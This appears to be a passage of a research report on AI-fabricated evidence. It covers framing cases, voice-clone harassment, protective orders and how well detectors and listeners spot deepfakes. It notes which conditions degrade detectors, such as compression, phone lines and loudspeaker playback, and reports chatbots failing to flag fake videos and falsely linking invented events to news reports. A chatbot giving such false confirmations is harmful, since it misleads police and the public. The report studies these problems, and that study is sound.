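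An investigator who fabricates evidence would face even fewer checks, because most of the safeguards discussed so far rely on a police officer to question what a member of the public has handed over. In Britain, a Derbyshire Constabulary officer is under criminal investigation for suspected perverting the course of justice, over claims of fabricating evidence with AI, according to *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026). The article cites the BBC, which reported that this was thought to be the first case of its kind in the country. This remains an allegation, and an AI-written document would count as synthetic impersonation only if it passed as the words of a witness or suspect.

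### Fakes that police exposed quickly

In October 2026, someone tried to frame a student at Riverview High School, in a suburb of Tampa, Florida, for threatening to shoot up the school. The attempt failed within a day. The school had received an email with a screenshot of an Instagram post that made the threat and appeared to come from the boy's account. According to 凤凰网's *15岁少女用AI修图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, police interviewed him and confirmed that he had not posted it. Detectives soon realized the image had been altered with AI and traced the email to his ex-girlfriend, a 15-year-old former student. She admitted that she sent the tip and knew the image was altered. The boy received no punishment.

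This is much firmer evidence of AI-assisted framing than anything in the Sims case, because the girl confessed and police had identified the alteration separately. The Hillsborough County Sheriff's Office did not disclose which tool she used, how convincing the image was or how detectives recognized that it had been altered. They may have spotted a visual flaw or checked the boy's account and found no such post.

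The police charged her with three offenses, including making an electronic threat of a mass shooting, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Although she had not threatened to shoot anyone herself, a threat invented to blame someone else is still a threat, and the school has to respond to it as it would to any other.

On October 7, 2025, a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, told police that a stranger had forced his way into her home. Officers found no sign of a crime, but she showed them a picture of the man. She later called again and said that he had also sexually assaulted her. When officers returned, they sent the images to a detective, who immediately recognized a prank popular on TikTok, according to *St. Pete police say woman faked crime using AI-generated image*, by the local station FOX 13. Participants in the prank photograph a room at home, ask an AI tool to add a strange man,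 often one who looks homeless, and send the result to a relative.

Investigators later found the picture in a folder of deleted images, and she had created it days before the supposed attack. Police charging documents quoted by Marcus in *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story* (*The Independent*) identify ChatGPT as the source. She admitted she had invented the attack and said she was depressed and wanted attention. According to a police report, she denied following any trend. In December she pleaded no contest to making a false report, and a judge put her on probation and fined her.

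The detective first became suspicious because the picture resembled others the detective had seen online, so an invented intruder in a less familiar style might have gone unnoticed. The deleted file is stronger evidence because it dated from days before the reported attack. The false report still took up a good deal of police work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1479* (2026) lists rescue personnel and the forensic collection of DNA as part of the response.

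The picture showed nobody real, so the woman gave the police no particular person to arrest. That limits the harm but doesn't remove it, because officers who believe they have a photograph of a rapist will look for a man who matches it, and a generated face may happen to resemble someone who lives nearby.

The same prank can bring police to a home even when the fabricator doesn't lie to them directly. In Montgomery County, Maryland, a woman sent her husband an AI image of a man lying on their couch under a blanket and claimed he had forced his way in. Eight police cars went to the house. NewsNation's *Woman charged after using AI image in false police report* says officers found her sitting on the couch, with a phone on a tripod pointed at the front door. She admitted the prank, and police charged her with making false statements. A frightened relative can be a more convincing witness than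 the fabricator because he believes what he is reporting. Marcus reports that the prank has also led to false police calls in Texas, Washington and England.

A video shown to a sheriff's deputy in Lake Mary, near Orlando, was even easier to disprove. On March 24, 2026, a man approached the deputy inside a store and said he had seen people getting into the deputy's marked patrol car. He showed the deputy a clip of about three seconds in which two people appeared to do so. The deputy checked the car and found nothing missing or disturbed. Investigators then watched the store's surveillance footage, which showed nobody had gone near the car.

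That comparison establishes that the break-in did not happen, but not how the man made the clip. The Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026) presents the use of AI as fact in its headline, but its text describes the video as "believed to have been created" with AI. Detectives also found that the man had posted about the encounter on social media, apparently for attention. Officers arrested him in Puerto Rico two weeks later, and El Nuevo Día, a newspaper there, reported that prosecutors in San Juan might bring their own charges. The Florida charges, which remain allegations, include two felonies, one of them fabricating physical evidence.

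In all four cases, police had something to compare the fake with: a student they could question, a home without signs of a crime, a woman safe on her couch, an undisturbed car. Sims could deny sending the text, but officers would expect the same denial from someone who had sent it. The boy in Riverview was in a similar position, but detectives cleared him in a day. A threat to a school gets several detectives' attention right away, while an alleged breach of bond is routine work that one officer may handle in minutes.

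Fakes become news when somebody exposes them, so these cases are not evidence that police usually catch them. If a fabricated screenshot leads to a guilty plea, court records will show only a conviction, and the accused person's earlier denials will look like anyone else's. Sims turned down a plea deal on her battery charge, but a defendant with less money, or with children to look after, might well accept one over a text they never sent.

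### Framing people before generative AI

People could frame one another with electronic messages long before image generators existed. The main method was to send real messages from an account or phone that seemed to belong to the target. For example, someone could open an email or social media account in the target's name, or buy a prepaid phone, and then send threats to themselves.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ian Diaz, a deputy U.S. marshal in California, and his then wife posed online as his former girlfriend in 2016 and sent themselves threatening messages. They also used personal ads to lure men into supposed "rape fantasies," staged hoax assaults on the wife, and reported the former girlfriend to the police. The former girlfriend spent nearly three months in jail. In 2023 a federal judge sentenced Diaz to just over ten years in prison.

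That case did far more harm than the Sims case, and the couple used no AI. They succeeded by persisting and by combining different kinds of evidence. The police had a complainant, a stream of messages, a plausible motive and strange men turning up at the house. Diaz's job in law enforcement may also have made him easier to believe.

A fabricator who sends himself a threat from a prepaid phone has an advantage over one who fakes a screenshot, because the phone company's records will confirm that he received the message when he claims he did. Only the sender's identity is false, so an officer who checks the records may come away more convinced. A faked screenshot lacks this support, and records like those in the Sims case may expose it. But the older method of sending real messages leaves traces of whoever set up the accounts and phones, such as login addresses, purchase records and locations.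 Someone who only makes a picture leaves most of the evidence on their own device, where police might not look unless they already suspect that person.

Faking an image of a text message was also easy before generative AI. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defense show the jury how easily texts can be faked. The defense had offered nothing to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. Still, it would have had little reason to propose the demonstration if faking a text had required an expert.

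AI therefore seems to help least with faking text messages, the kind of evidence at issue in the best-known case. It helps more with fakes that once required skill, equipment or accomplices. The St. Petersburg woman would previously have needed a man willing to pose, or a fair amount of practice with an image editor, to produce a photograph of an intruder in her living room. A video of two people climbing into a particular patrol car would have required actors willing to do so. Before voice cloning, a threatening voicemail in the target's voice required a good mimic or a suitable recording of the target.

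A fabricator could also combine the two methods by using a prepaid phone to leave a voicemail in the target's cloned voice. The phone records would show a genuine call, and anyone who knew the target might recognize the voice. None of the cases described here did this, and the fabricator would still have to explain why the call came from an unfamiliar number. But people who make threats often hide their numbers, so the explanation would not sound strange.

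Awareness of AI can also lead the authorities to mistake real images for fabricated ones. In 2021, police and prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused Raffaela Spone, the mother of a teenage cheerleader, of doctoring photos and videos of other girls. The case became famous as an early example of deepfake harassment, but the images were real, according to Gizmodo. In May 2021, prosecutors dropped the charges that contained the doctoring allegations. Spone had sent anonymous messages about the girls, however, and in March 2022 a court found her guilty of misdemeanor harassment. She appealed the conviction. She later sued the district attorney, the arresting officers and one of the families for defamation.

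In the Spone case, the authorities accused someone of a forgery that had not happened. A girl who appears in an embarrassing video has a reason to call it fake, and she may be telling the truth. But police who accept her denial without examining the file make the same error as police who accept a screenshot without examining the phone. The case is also a reason to be cautious about later stories in which people say AI made the evidence against them.

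### Temporary protective orders

Judge Schlegel's hypothetical, in which his wife uses a clone of his voice to fake a threatening message and takes it to a courthouse, combines several of these problems. A spouse has plenty of recordings to copy and knows how the other person talks when angry and which threats would sound plausible. Unlike a stranger, a spouse can also swear that she recognizes the voice.

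In California her sworn statement alone might be enough for a basic temporary order, so the recording would matter most for harsher terms, such as removing someone from a shared home. To get that term at this stage, the applicant has to show, among other things, that the person has assaulted or threatens to assault her or someone in her care, and a recorded threat is direct evidence of this.

The husband would normally get a hearing about three weeks later. By then he might have found somewhere else to live, handed over any guns and missed several weekends with his children. The recording could do its greatest damage at this hearing, even though he could answer it there. In many domestic cases a judge has little to go on except two people's conflicting accounts, and has to decide which is more likely to be true. If one has a recording in which the other appears to make a threat, simply denying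 it will probably not be enough. The husband would need an expert or evidence such as phone records showing that he made no call, but many people in family court do not even have a lawyer.

Refusing to act on recordings until someone has tested them would endanger people who really are under threat. An abuser's voicemail may be the best evidence a victim has, and she may need protection that night. A judge could instead sign the protective order and, at the same time, ask when the message arrived, what number it came from, and whether it is still on the phone. A fabricator can prepare answers, but those answers commit her to details that the other side can check before the hearing. An audio file that isn't linked to any call deserves more suspicion than a voicemail still in the phone's inbox.

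It is unknown whether anyone has obtained an order this way, and a successful fabricator would have no reason to reveal it. Many temporary orders also end without a detailed ruling because the applicant drops the request, the couple reach an agreement or the judge declines to extend the order. A fake could therefore escape public notice, as the one in *Hernandez* nearly did.

A temporary order would also make the next fabrication much easier. Once a judge has forbidden the husband to contact his wife, she no longer needs to imitate his voice convincingly or even fake a threat. In California, an officer called to a reported breach of a domestic violence order must arrest the person if the officer has probable cause to believe the person knew of the order and broke it. A fake screenshot of a text from the husband reading "can we talk?" might be enough to get him arrested.

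## Fake recordings and chatbots that turn the public against a target

A fabricator can deceive colleagues, relatives or strangers instead of an official, and leave them to call the police, demand the target's dismissal or turn up at the target's door. These people often believe what they are reporting, so questions designed to catch a liar will not reveal that the report is false.

### The Pikesville recording

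On January 17, 2024, an audio clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult his Black students and the local Jewish community. The speaker complained of "ungrateful Black kids who can't test their way out of a paper bag" and named people he said the school should not have hired. Eiswert, who had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, had said none of it. According to police and prosecutors, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had cloned his voice.

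Darien had a motive. Eiswert had begun investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorized to his roommate, supposedly for coaching girls' soccer, according to charging documents reported by The Baltimore Banner. Eiswert also told detectives that he had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract.

Darien needed very few people to spread the clip. According to the statement of facts a prosecutor read in court, reported in *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), two teachers received the recording from a Gmail account that police later tied to Darien. The subject line was "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording." Darien had also received a copy, which made him look like one more recipient. The recording was on social media about 30 minutes later. One of the teachers told police she had forwarded it to a student who she knew would spread it quickly, and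 to the media and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. A popular Instagram account about crime also posted it. Most people who shared it after that had no reason to know where it came from.

The school system removed Eiswert from the school immediately. So many angry people phoned the front desk that parents with ordinary questions had trouble getting through. Someone sent Eiswert a message saying that everyone would be better off with him "on the other side of dirt." Police patrolled his home, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and sent more officers to the school because staff felt unsafe. Teachers who thought the clip was genuine worried that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one person took sensitive calls in a car in the parking lot. The clip was fake, but their worry about being recorded was partly justified, because Darien had made the clone using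 audio of a private conversation in the principal's office.

The fake recording also harmed someone whose voice was not in it. The speaker said "Kathy, I'm done," and listeners concluded he meant Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Albert alleges that people threatened her online and called for her resignation, that she installed security cameras, and that her husband slept with a baseball bat nearby. The Baltimore Banner reported that she also accuses the school system of failing to correct the record. No court has tested these claims.

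Eiswert denied making the remarks from the start and said he believed someone had used AI. Billy Burke, the head of his union, was the only official to support that explanation publicly, and he received harassing emails too. Many current and former students believed the clip. Their suspicion was not unreasonable, since a principal who had made the remarks could also have blamed AI, hoping to benefit from the liar's dividend. Eiswert therefore could not clear himself by denial alone.

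### How police traced the clip to Darien

Eiswert told detectives he suspected Darien when they interviewed him on the day the clip appeared. Besides the Gmail account, police found searches for OpenAI tools that Darien had made on the school's network in December and January. These searches are weak evidence, because the large language models described in the charging documents mainly produce text, and a school employee could have many reasons to look for them.

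Police also consulted two outside analysts. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that a person had then edited the file and added background noise to make it more realistic. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had manipulated the recording and spliced several recordings together. As described in the charging documents, Farid's finding would also fit a forgery assembled from genuine speech. According to an NPR report carried by WGCU News (2024), the experts concluded that the recording was suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. Police chief Robert McCullough was more definite, saying at a news conference quoted by 10News, "It's been determined the recording was generated through the use of artificial intelligence technology."

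The best evidence came later. Police had a warrant for Darien's phone but could not get into it for nine months, so they cannot have read it before October 2024, about six months after his arrest. Detectives then learned, apparently from the phone, that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning," opened an account on a cloning website, paid for a subscription and uploaded the office conversation. He had also put a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" in his Gmail account. Audio analysis could suggest that the voice was synthetic, but police needed records like these to show who had made it and from what.

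Police arrested Darien on April 25, 2024, at an airport where he was trying to board a flight to Houston. A year later he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor, disturbing school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove their case but does not admit guilt. Prosecutors dropped charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. They asked for six months in jail, the maximum for the offense, and the judge gave him four, citing his apology, according to KVIA.

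No trial tested the evidence, and Darien accepted responsibility only "for my part." Still, the account-level evidence is detailed, and the judge said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the recording. This is probably the best-documented use of a voice clone against a target among the cases so far. Darien's much longer federal sentence, two decades according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026), is unrelated to the clip.

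The penalty was light partly because of the laws available at the time. Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, backed a bill to ban using AI to impersonate people, but it failed in Maryland's 2025 legislative session. Eiswert, now a middle school principal, sued Darien and the school system, accusing the school system of refusing to correct the record. The Baltimore Banner reported a settlement on undisclosed terms.

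The school system faced a difficult decision in January 2024. Leaving Eiswert in the building might have put him in danger even if every official had believed him. But an employer can send someone home for safety and tell parents in the same announcement that nobody has yet established whether the recording is genuine. Saying so does little harm if the recording turns out to be real.

### James Florence's chatbots

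Strangers can also harass a victim directly, without involving any authority. James Florence, an information technology worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent about 16 years impersonating women he knew, and used chatbots near the end. He gave strangers a victim's address and invited them there. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 and admitted the basic facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). Florence was not trying to make the police or an employer act against these women, so they were not targets in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

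His main victim was a university professor. He had attended parties at her house, according to the Plymouth Independent. In late 2017 he posted an ad, written as if by her, in a Craigslist section for casual sex. He later opened at least seven Reddit accounts using her name and pictures. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he created at least three chatbots of her on two platforms.

On sites of this kind, a user writes a character profile that a language model draws on when it answers other users. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, the details Florence supplied included the professor's date of birth, job, hobbies and usual style of dress, her husband's name, and the date her mother died. If a user asked where the professor lived, the chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

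The statement of facts does not record any men coming to the professor's house. The FBI agent based the account of the chatbot's answer on subscriber information and a conversation with a chatbot administrator. It describes what the chatbot could produce, not a logged exchange with a particular user. The professor did receive dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers, but the statement links them to her images and information online in general, so it is unclear how many came from people who had used the chatbots.

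It is also unclear how much the chatbots deceived anyone. One of the platforms, Crushon.ai, openly advertised AI characters for sexual chat, so its users presumably knew they were talking to software. Some may still have believed that a real woman at that address wanted visitors, while others may have thought the address was part of the fiction. The Craigslist ad and the Reddit accounts were clearer cases of impersonation, because readers would have thought the professor had written them.

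Ian Diaz and his wife had years earlier used personal ads to send men to a house, so the tactic did not depend on AI. A chatbot saves labor because it can talk with many strangers at any hour and stay in character, whereas someone has to answer each reply to an ad. Crushon.ai had a rule against using images of real people, including people the user knew, but it evidently did not stop Florence.

Florence hid his identity with VPNs, which disguise a user's internet address, and foreign email services that do not respond to American law enforcement. Investigators caught him by tracing abusive Twitter accounts to a Google email account with a recovery phone number that AT&T's records connected to him.

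In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025). The sentence also covered many other acts of cyberstalking and the possession of child sexual abuse images, so it gives little indication of what he would have received for the chatbots alone. Twitter refused a request to remove a fake account in another victim's name, and the account was still public in February 2025, after his arrest.

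### Sincere calls about an invented intruder

The prank behind the false reports in St. Petersburg and Montgomery County spread widely in October 2025. The St. Petersburg woman lied to the police herself, but most participants deceived only a relative or friend. In Shawano County, Wisconsin, a girl sent a generated picture to her parents. "Like any parent would, they panicked and called 911 right away," Sheriff George Lenzner said, according to TCH Daily News.

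Calls like this are hard for a dispatcher to doubt. The parent gives a true name, calls from their own phone, answers every question honestly and stays on the line. If the dispatcher calls back, the same frightened person answers. The call may have none of the warning signs of a paid hoax caller. A recording of it would not reveal the fake either, because the voice is human and the dispatcher never sees the fake picture.

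The most useful question for a dispatcher to ask is probably how the caller knows about the intruder. If the caller says "My daughter sent me a photo," the dispatcher learns that the caller has seen nothing firsthand, and can ask the parent to call the daughter on another phone while officers are on their way. This will not always settle the matter, because a child hiding from a real burglar may send a photo and then not answer the phone. A dispatcher who dismissed secondhand reports would also have dismissed the woman in *Case v. Montana*.

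In a statement quoted by KRTV, the police in Salem, Massachusetts, called the prank "stupid and potentially dangerous" and said that officers treat each report as an actual burglary in progress. They also said that several recipients had believed there was an intruder. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, classes the trend as an incident rather than a hazard because it had already led to false 911 calls.

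A variant reached Oak Harbor High School in Washington State, which had been the target of a hoax shooting report in 2023. According to Futurism's *Hold It Right There, Kid*, local police warned about images that seemed to show a homeless man on the campus. Such a picture could frighten hundreds of parents at once. The lack of other 911 calls helped police in Wenatchee recognize an earlier hoax, but a convincing image shared among parents might prompt many sincere calls and remove that clue.

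The law has to distinguish between the person who lied and the person who called the police. A parent who believes the picture has not knowingly made a false report. The child who sent it lied to the parent, not to the police, and may only have wanted a funny reaction to post online. According to WHIO, the sheriff's office in Brown County, Ohio, dealt with two false reports of home invasions within 24 hours and reported criminal charges against both juveniles involved, but did not specify the charges. WCPO noted that a 2023 Ohio law makes swatting a felony and covers anyone who reports false information to the police or emergency services.

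Whether such a law applies to someone who merely frightened another person into calling depends on its wording and on what the sender expected. Courts have long been able to punish a person who commits an offense through an innocent person, but prosecutors would still have to prove the required state of mind. That is easy to prove if the sender wrote "call the police!" and much harder if the sender planned to admit the prank a minute later. Salem police warned that pranksters could face charges under Massachusetts law on false reports even if nobody gets hurt, according to Good Morning America.

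Someone with a grudge could exploit the same weakness deliberately. He could send the target's relative a fake picture of the inside of the target's home, so that the worried relative calls the police and he doesn't have to phone in a hoax himself. He would need a photograph of the room and a sender the relative would believe. The reported pranksters had both because they lived there, which may be why the published cases are family jokes rather than attacks by strangers.

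### Who was deceived and for how long

| Case | Who was deceived | Who took action | How long before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikesville | Colleagues, students, parents and the wider public | Members of the public complained to the school, which removed Eiswert | Police began the same day but announced a result after 99 days |
| Florence | Strangers online, though chatbot users probably knew it was software | Strangers contacted the victim herself | Months or years, with no routine check |
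| Intruder prank | A relative or friend | The deceived person called 911 | Usually until the sender confessed or officers reached the house |

The intruder story is the easiest to disprove because it concerns one house at one moment, and officers go there to check. It is also the most dangerous in the short run, because those officers arrive ready to confront a burglar. To disprove the Pikesville conversation, police instead had to trace an email account and wait for audio analysis, and by then Eiswert had been out of his school for more than three months.

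The truth also does more good when it reaches everyone who believed the lie. The parents in Wisconsin needed only to hear from their daughter. But no police department could contact everyone who had heard the Pikesville clip, and the judge who sentenced Darien expected a "good section of the community" to always see Eiswert differently. Albert claims that in 2026, two years after the arrest, the top search results for her name still referred to the recording.

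## How well software and people detect synthetic media

Police took 99 days to announce that the Pikesville recording was fake. In about a tenth of a second, detection software can score how likely a short clip is to be synthetic. The best speech detectors now make very few mistakes on clean recordings, but they make more on phone calls and heavily compressed files, which are often all that police and courts have. When fakes are rare, even a fairly good detector can flag many more genuine recordings than fake ones.

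### What detectors measure

A speech generator builds a sound wave from a compact description, such as the codes that the Qwen system predicts, and the result differs slightly from a recording of a person talking. Some of the differences lie in high frequencies that listeners hardly notice. *SONAR* (2025) describes a detector designed to use these high-frequency differences. Lowering the sampling rate of the test recordings from 16 to 4 kHz, which removes every frequency above 2 kHz, raised the error rate from about 6% toward 50%, the rate for random guessing. A traditional phone line carries frequencies up to about 3.4 kHz, so it removes less than this test did but still cuts off much of the useful range.

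Image detectors use several kinds of trace. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors that work differently. One classifies the features that a general-purpose vision model extracts from the picture. Another relies on how closely a diffusion model, the noise-removing kind of generator described earlier, can reproduce the picture, because such a model tends to reproduce generated pictures better than photographs. A third examines neighboring pixels for regular patterns that generators leave when they enlarge a small image. Video detectors mostly examine faces, and some compare frames to find unnatural changes. People who check videos themselves also compare the mouth movements with the sound, as the judge in *Mendones* did.

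To train a detector, developers collect thousands of genuine and synthetic files, label them, and adjust a network until it gives the synthetic ones higher scores. Many speech detectors start from a large model already trained on ordinary speech, so developers need to train only a small part from scratch. A weakness of this method is that any difference between the genuine and synthetic files can serve as a cue. If the fakes in a collection happen to have shorter silences, a detector can do very well by measuring silence. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors have nearly solved most public datasets through shortcuts of this kind, which do not help with fakes in real use.

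### Error rates and thresholds

A detector gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which items are treated as fake. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items the detector wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of fakes it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, so a seller can make either rate look excellent by letting the other get worse.

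To compare detectors with one number, researchers usually adjust each detector's threshold until its two error rates match, then report that equal error rate. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine items. This is useful for ranking, but researchers can find the matching threshold only because they already know which test items are fake. A detective with one disputed voicemail has to use whatever threshold the software came with. Equal rates also may not suit the detective. If officers would arrest someone because a detector flagged his alibi recording, they should want very few false positives, even if that means missing some fakes.

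### Tests on speech

Detectors do best on short, clean clips. Podonos runs a leaderboard that scores them against answers it keeps secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe its October 2026 release, which covers 28 systems. The test has 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine and half made by about 25 speech generators. Two detectors from Neural Defend, the company where the three work, shared first place with three errors each, an accuracy of 99.93%. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* gives the same accuracy for the leader and lists 13 systems above 95%. Only two systems had reached that level in May.

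Podonos tests each detector at its maker's default threshold, and some make far more errors of one kind than the other. Corsound AI's detector flagged only 1.0% of genuine clips but missed 23.1% of fakes. Reality Defender's missed only 3.6% of fakes but flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted. A police department using Reality Defender's detector at its default threshold would see most real voices flagged as fake. Free detectors did worse, with nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scoring between 48% and 63%, close to guessing, apparently because their developers had trained most of them on speech from older generators.

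The clips are very different from courtroom evidence. They last less than five seconds on average, and the genuine ones come from three public collections of recorded speech that researchers have used for years. A detector may therefore have learned partly to recognize recordings of that type, which sound very different from a quarrel recorded on a phone in a kitchen. Companies see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so the list may leave out some poor ones. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the clips, but the October release included no results for them.

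A detector that looks nearly perfect in one test can perform poorly on fakes from unfamiliar generators. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 collections of real and fake speech. AASIST, an open-source detector, had an equal error rate of 0.82% on a 2019 collection from the same series as its training data, but 43% on fakes of public figures gathered from social media and video sites. A commercial detector from Whispeak did best overall, with an equal error rate of 3.00% when the researchers pooled all the collections and used one threshold. Its rate on the hardest collection was about 12%. Adding echo to recordings raised the error rates of three leading open-source systems by half.

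Compression can also make detection less accurate. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners barely hear, which may include the traces of synthesis. In one experiment in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a standard detector's error rate on speech collected from the internet rose from about 8% to 25% when the researchers compressed the files to 12 kilobits per second. At 48 kilobits per second, the rate hardly changed. The effect therefore depends on how heavily an app compresses the file, which a person forwarding a voice message may not know.

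Developers have tried to improve their detectors by adding training examples of genuine speech that they ran through an AI-based compressor and labeled as fake. This teaches the detector what such software does to sound and can lower the error rate on fakes. But the detector may also learn to treat compression itself as a sign of forgery and flag a real person's compressed voicemail.

*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of this kind. Its 102,726 clips covered English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with fakes from ten generators, including Qwen's. The organizers compressed many of the clips and added music, sound effects, echo or dropouts to some. The winning team had an equal error rate of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older open-source detector that had not been adapted to the task. The team that led the practice round with a rate of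 1.27% had 5.67% in the final, which included new languages, generators and distortions. The organizers simulated all the distortions, and only about one clip in ten went through a filter that imitates a phone line.

Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft tested detectors on actual phone calls. A fake voice in a call may come out of a loudspeaker, cross a room and enter a phone's microphone before the network compresses it, and each step can blur the traces of synthesis or add new ones. The researchers had 80 people in various countries play customers and fraudsters in improvised conversations with a call center. The participants used ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone, and produced 2,263 segments, about half with a fake voice. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine segments, the detector that the researchers judged best overall caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the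 phone but only 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

A hoax caller who holds a phone up to a laptop may therefore be harder to catch than one with better equipment. But training the detector on fakes sent through real calls helped a great deal, usually more than using a much bigger model. This is probably the published test closest to a dispatcher's situation, and the detector worked on 2 to 15 seconds of speech, so it could give a warning early in a call. However, the callers were discussing bank business, without screaming or recorded gunfire, so the same rates may not hold on an emergency line.

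### Tests on images and video

Chandra and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from material that people found suspicious in 2024, either flagged by social media users or submitted by journalists and others to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. A team of seven traced items to their sources, looked for signs of AI, and left out any items they could not classify. Leaving those out makes the test somewhat easier than real disputes, which are often about items that nobody can trace.

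Open-source detectors performed very poorly. Their score is the chance that they rate a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item, which is 50% for guessing. Most had come close to 100% on the datasets their developers originally used, but fell to between 43% and 63% on the new material. Commercial detectors did much better, but none of the 22 tested reached 90% accuracy. The best, in versions available in December 2024, correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio files.

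The audio figure probably overstates how well detectors perform, because when the team could not trace a recording, they labeled it fake only if they heard something wrong with it and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The best image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged, so a flag from it would deserve attention. But it missed 29% of the fakes, so a clean result would be weak evidence that a picture was real.

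Some of the failures are relevant to the cases described earlier. Background music made audio detectors miss more fakes, and Grigoras concluded that someone had added background noise to the Pikesville clip. Video detectors also did worse when the forger had changed an object, a place or a body rather than a face, and extra training did not fix this. The fake of two people getting into a patrol car would be hard for these detectors to catch if the faces were small or turned away. Chandra and colleagues left out pictures without a realistic human face, so their results don't cover screenshots of text messages. Detectors may not work on those screenshots, because a fake made with an image editor or a second phone contains no traces of AI.

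Both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, and the newer evidence is more limited for pictures than for speech. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews several later tests. In one, the accuracy of leading detectors fell toward chance on AI images realistic enough to fool people. In another, most open-source systems failed after simple reductions in picture quality. Sending a picture through a messaging app may unintentionally reduce its quality in a similar way.

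An officer or lawyer without a detector may ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They made 20 videos of false events with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible watermark with a free tool, and asked three chatbots both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of its 40 attempts, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermark in place, Grok failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Gemini made no mistakes.

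These numbers need careful reading because NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, though a refusal is much less harmful than a wrong answer. It also tested no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. The chatbot versions it tested date from January 2026 or earlier. Still, an OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated," and ChatGPT stated this in only 2.5% of the tests. The chatbots also sometimes supplied false support, as when ChatGPT and Gemini both linked an invented arrest of a six-year-old to news reports. Citing such an answer would make a police report look better supported.

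### What people can hear and see

People are good at recognizing whose voice a clone resembles, but they often can't tell that it is a clone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. The typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, compared with 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. A witness who swears that a recording is a particular man's voice may therefore be honest and right about the resemblance, even if that man never spoke the words.

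Another 300 listeners knew that some clips were synthetic and had to say which. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. All the voices belonged to strangers. A spouse might notice a wrong turn of phrase that these listeners could not, but some of Eiswert's own colleagues believed the Pikesville clip.

Public awareness of deepfakes may be making listeners more likely to mistake real speech for fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with results from a 2021 version of the game. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, although the generators had improved. Accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, which means players judged more than a third of genuine recordings to be fake.

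Müller and Choong read this as growing distrust of all recordings, which would help anyone who hopes to benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing a real recording as fake. They may be right, but the real clips had changed too. Two of the three collections that supplied them came out after the 2021 study, and one consists of speech from the internet, which could sound odd to a listener for reasons unrelated to AI. The players were also volunteers, and the game deliberately showed them more of the fakes that people found hard.

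Other experiments found the opposite bias. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners leaned toward calling clones human. Barrington and colleagues' listeners also accepted more clips as real than they rejected. Perhaps the direction of people's bias depends on what the task or the news has led them to expect. That would be a worry in court, where opposing lawyers will try to make jurors more or less suspicious of a recording.

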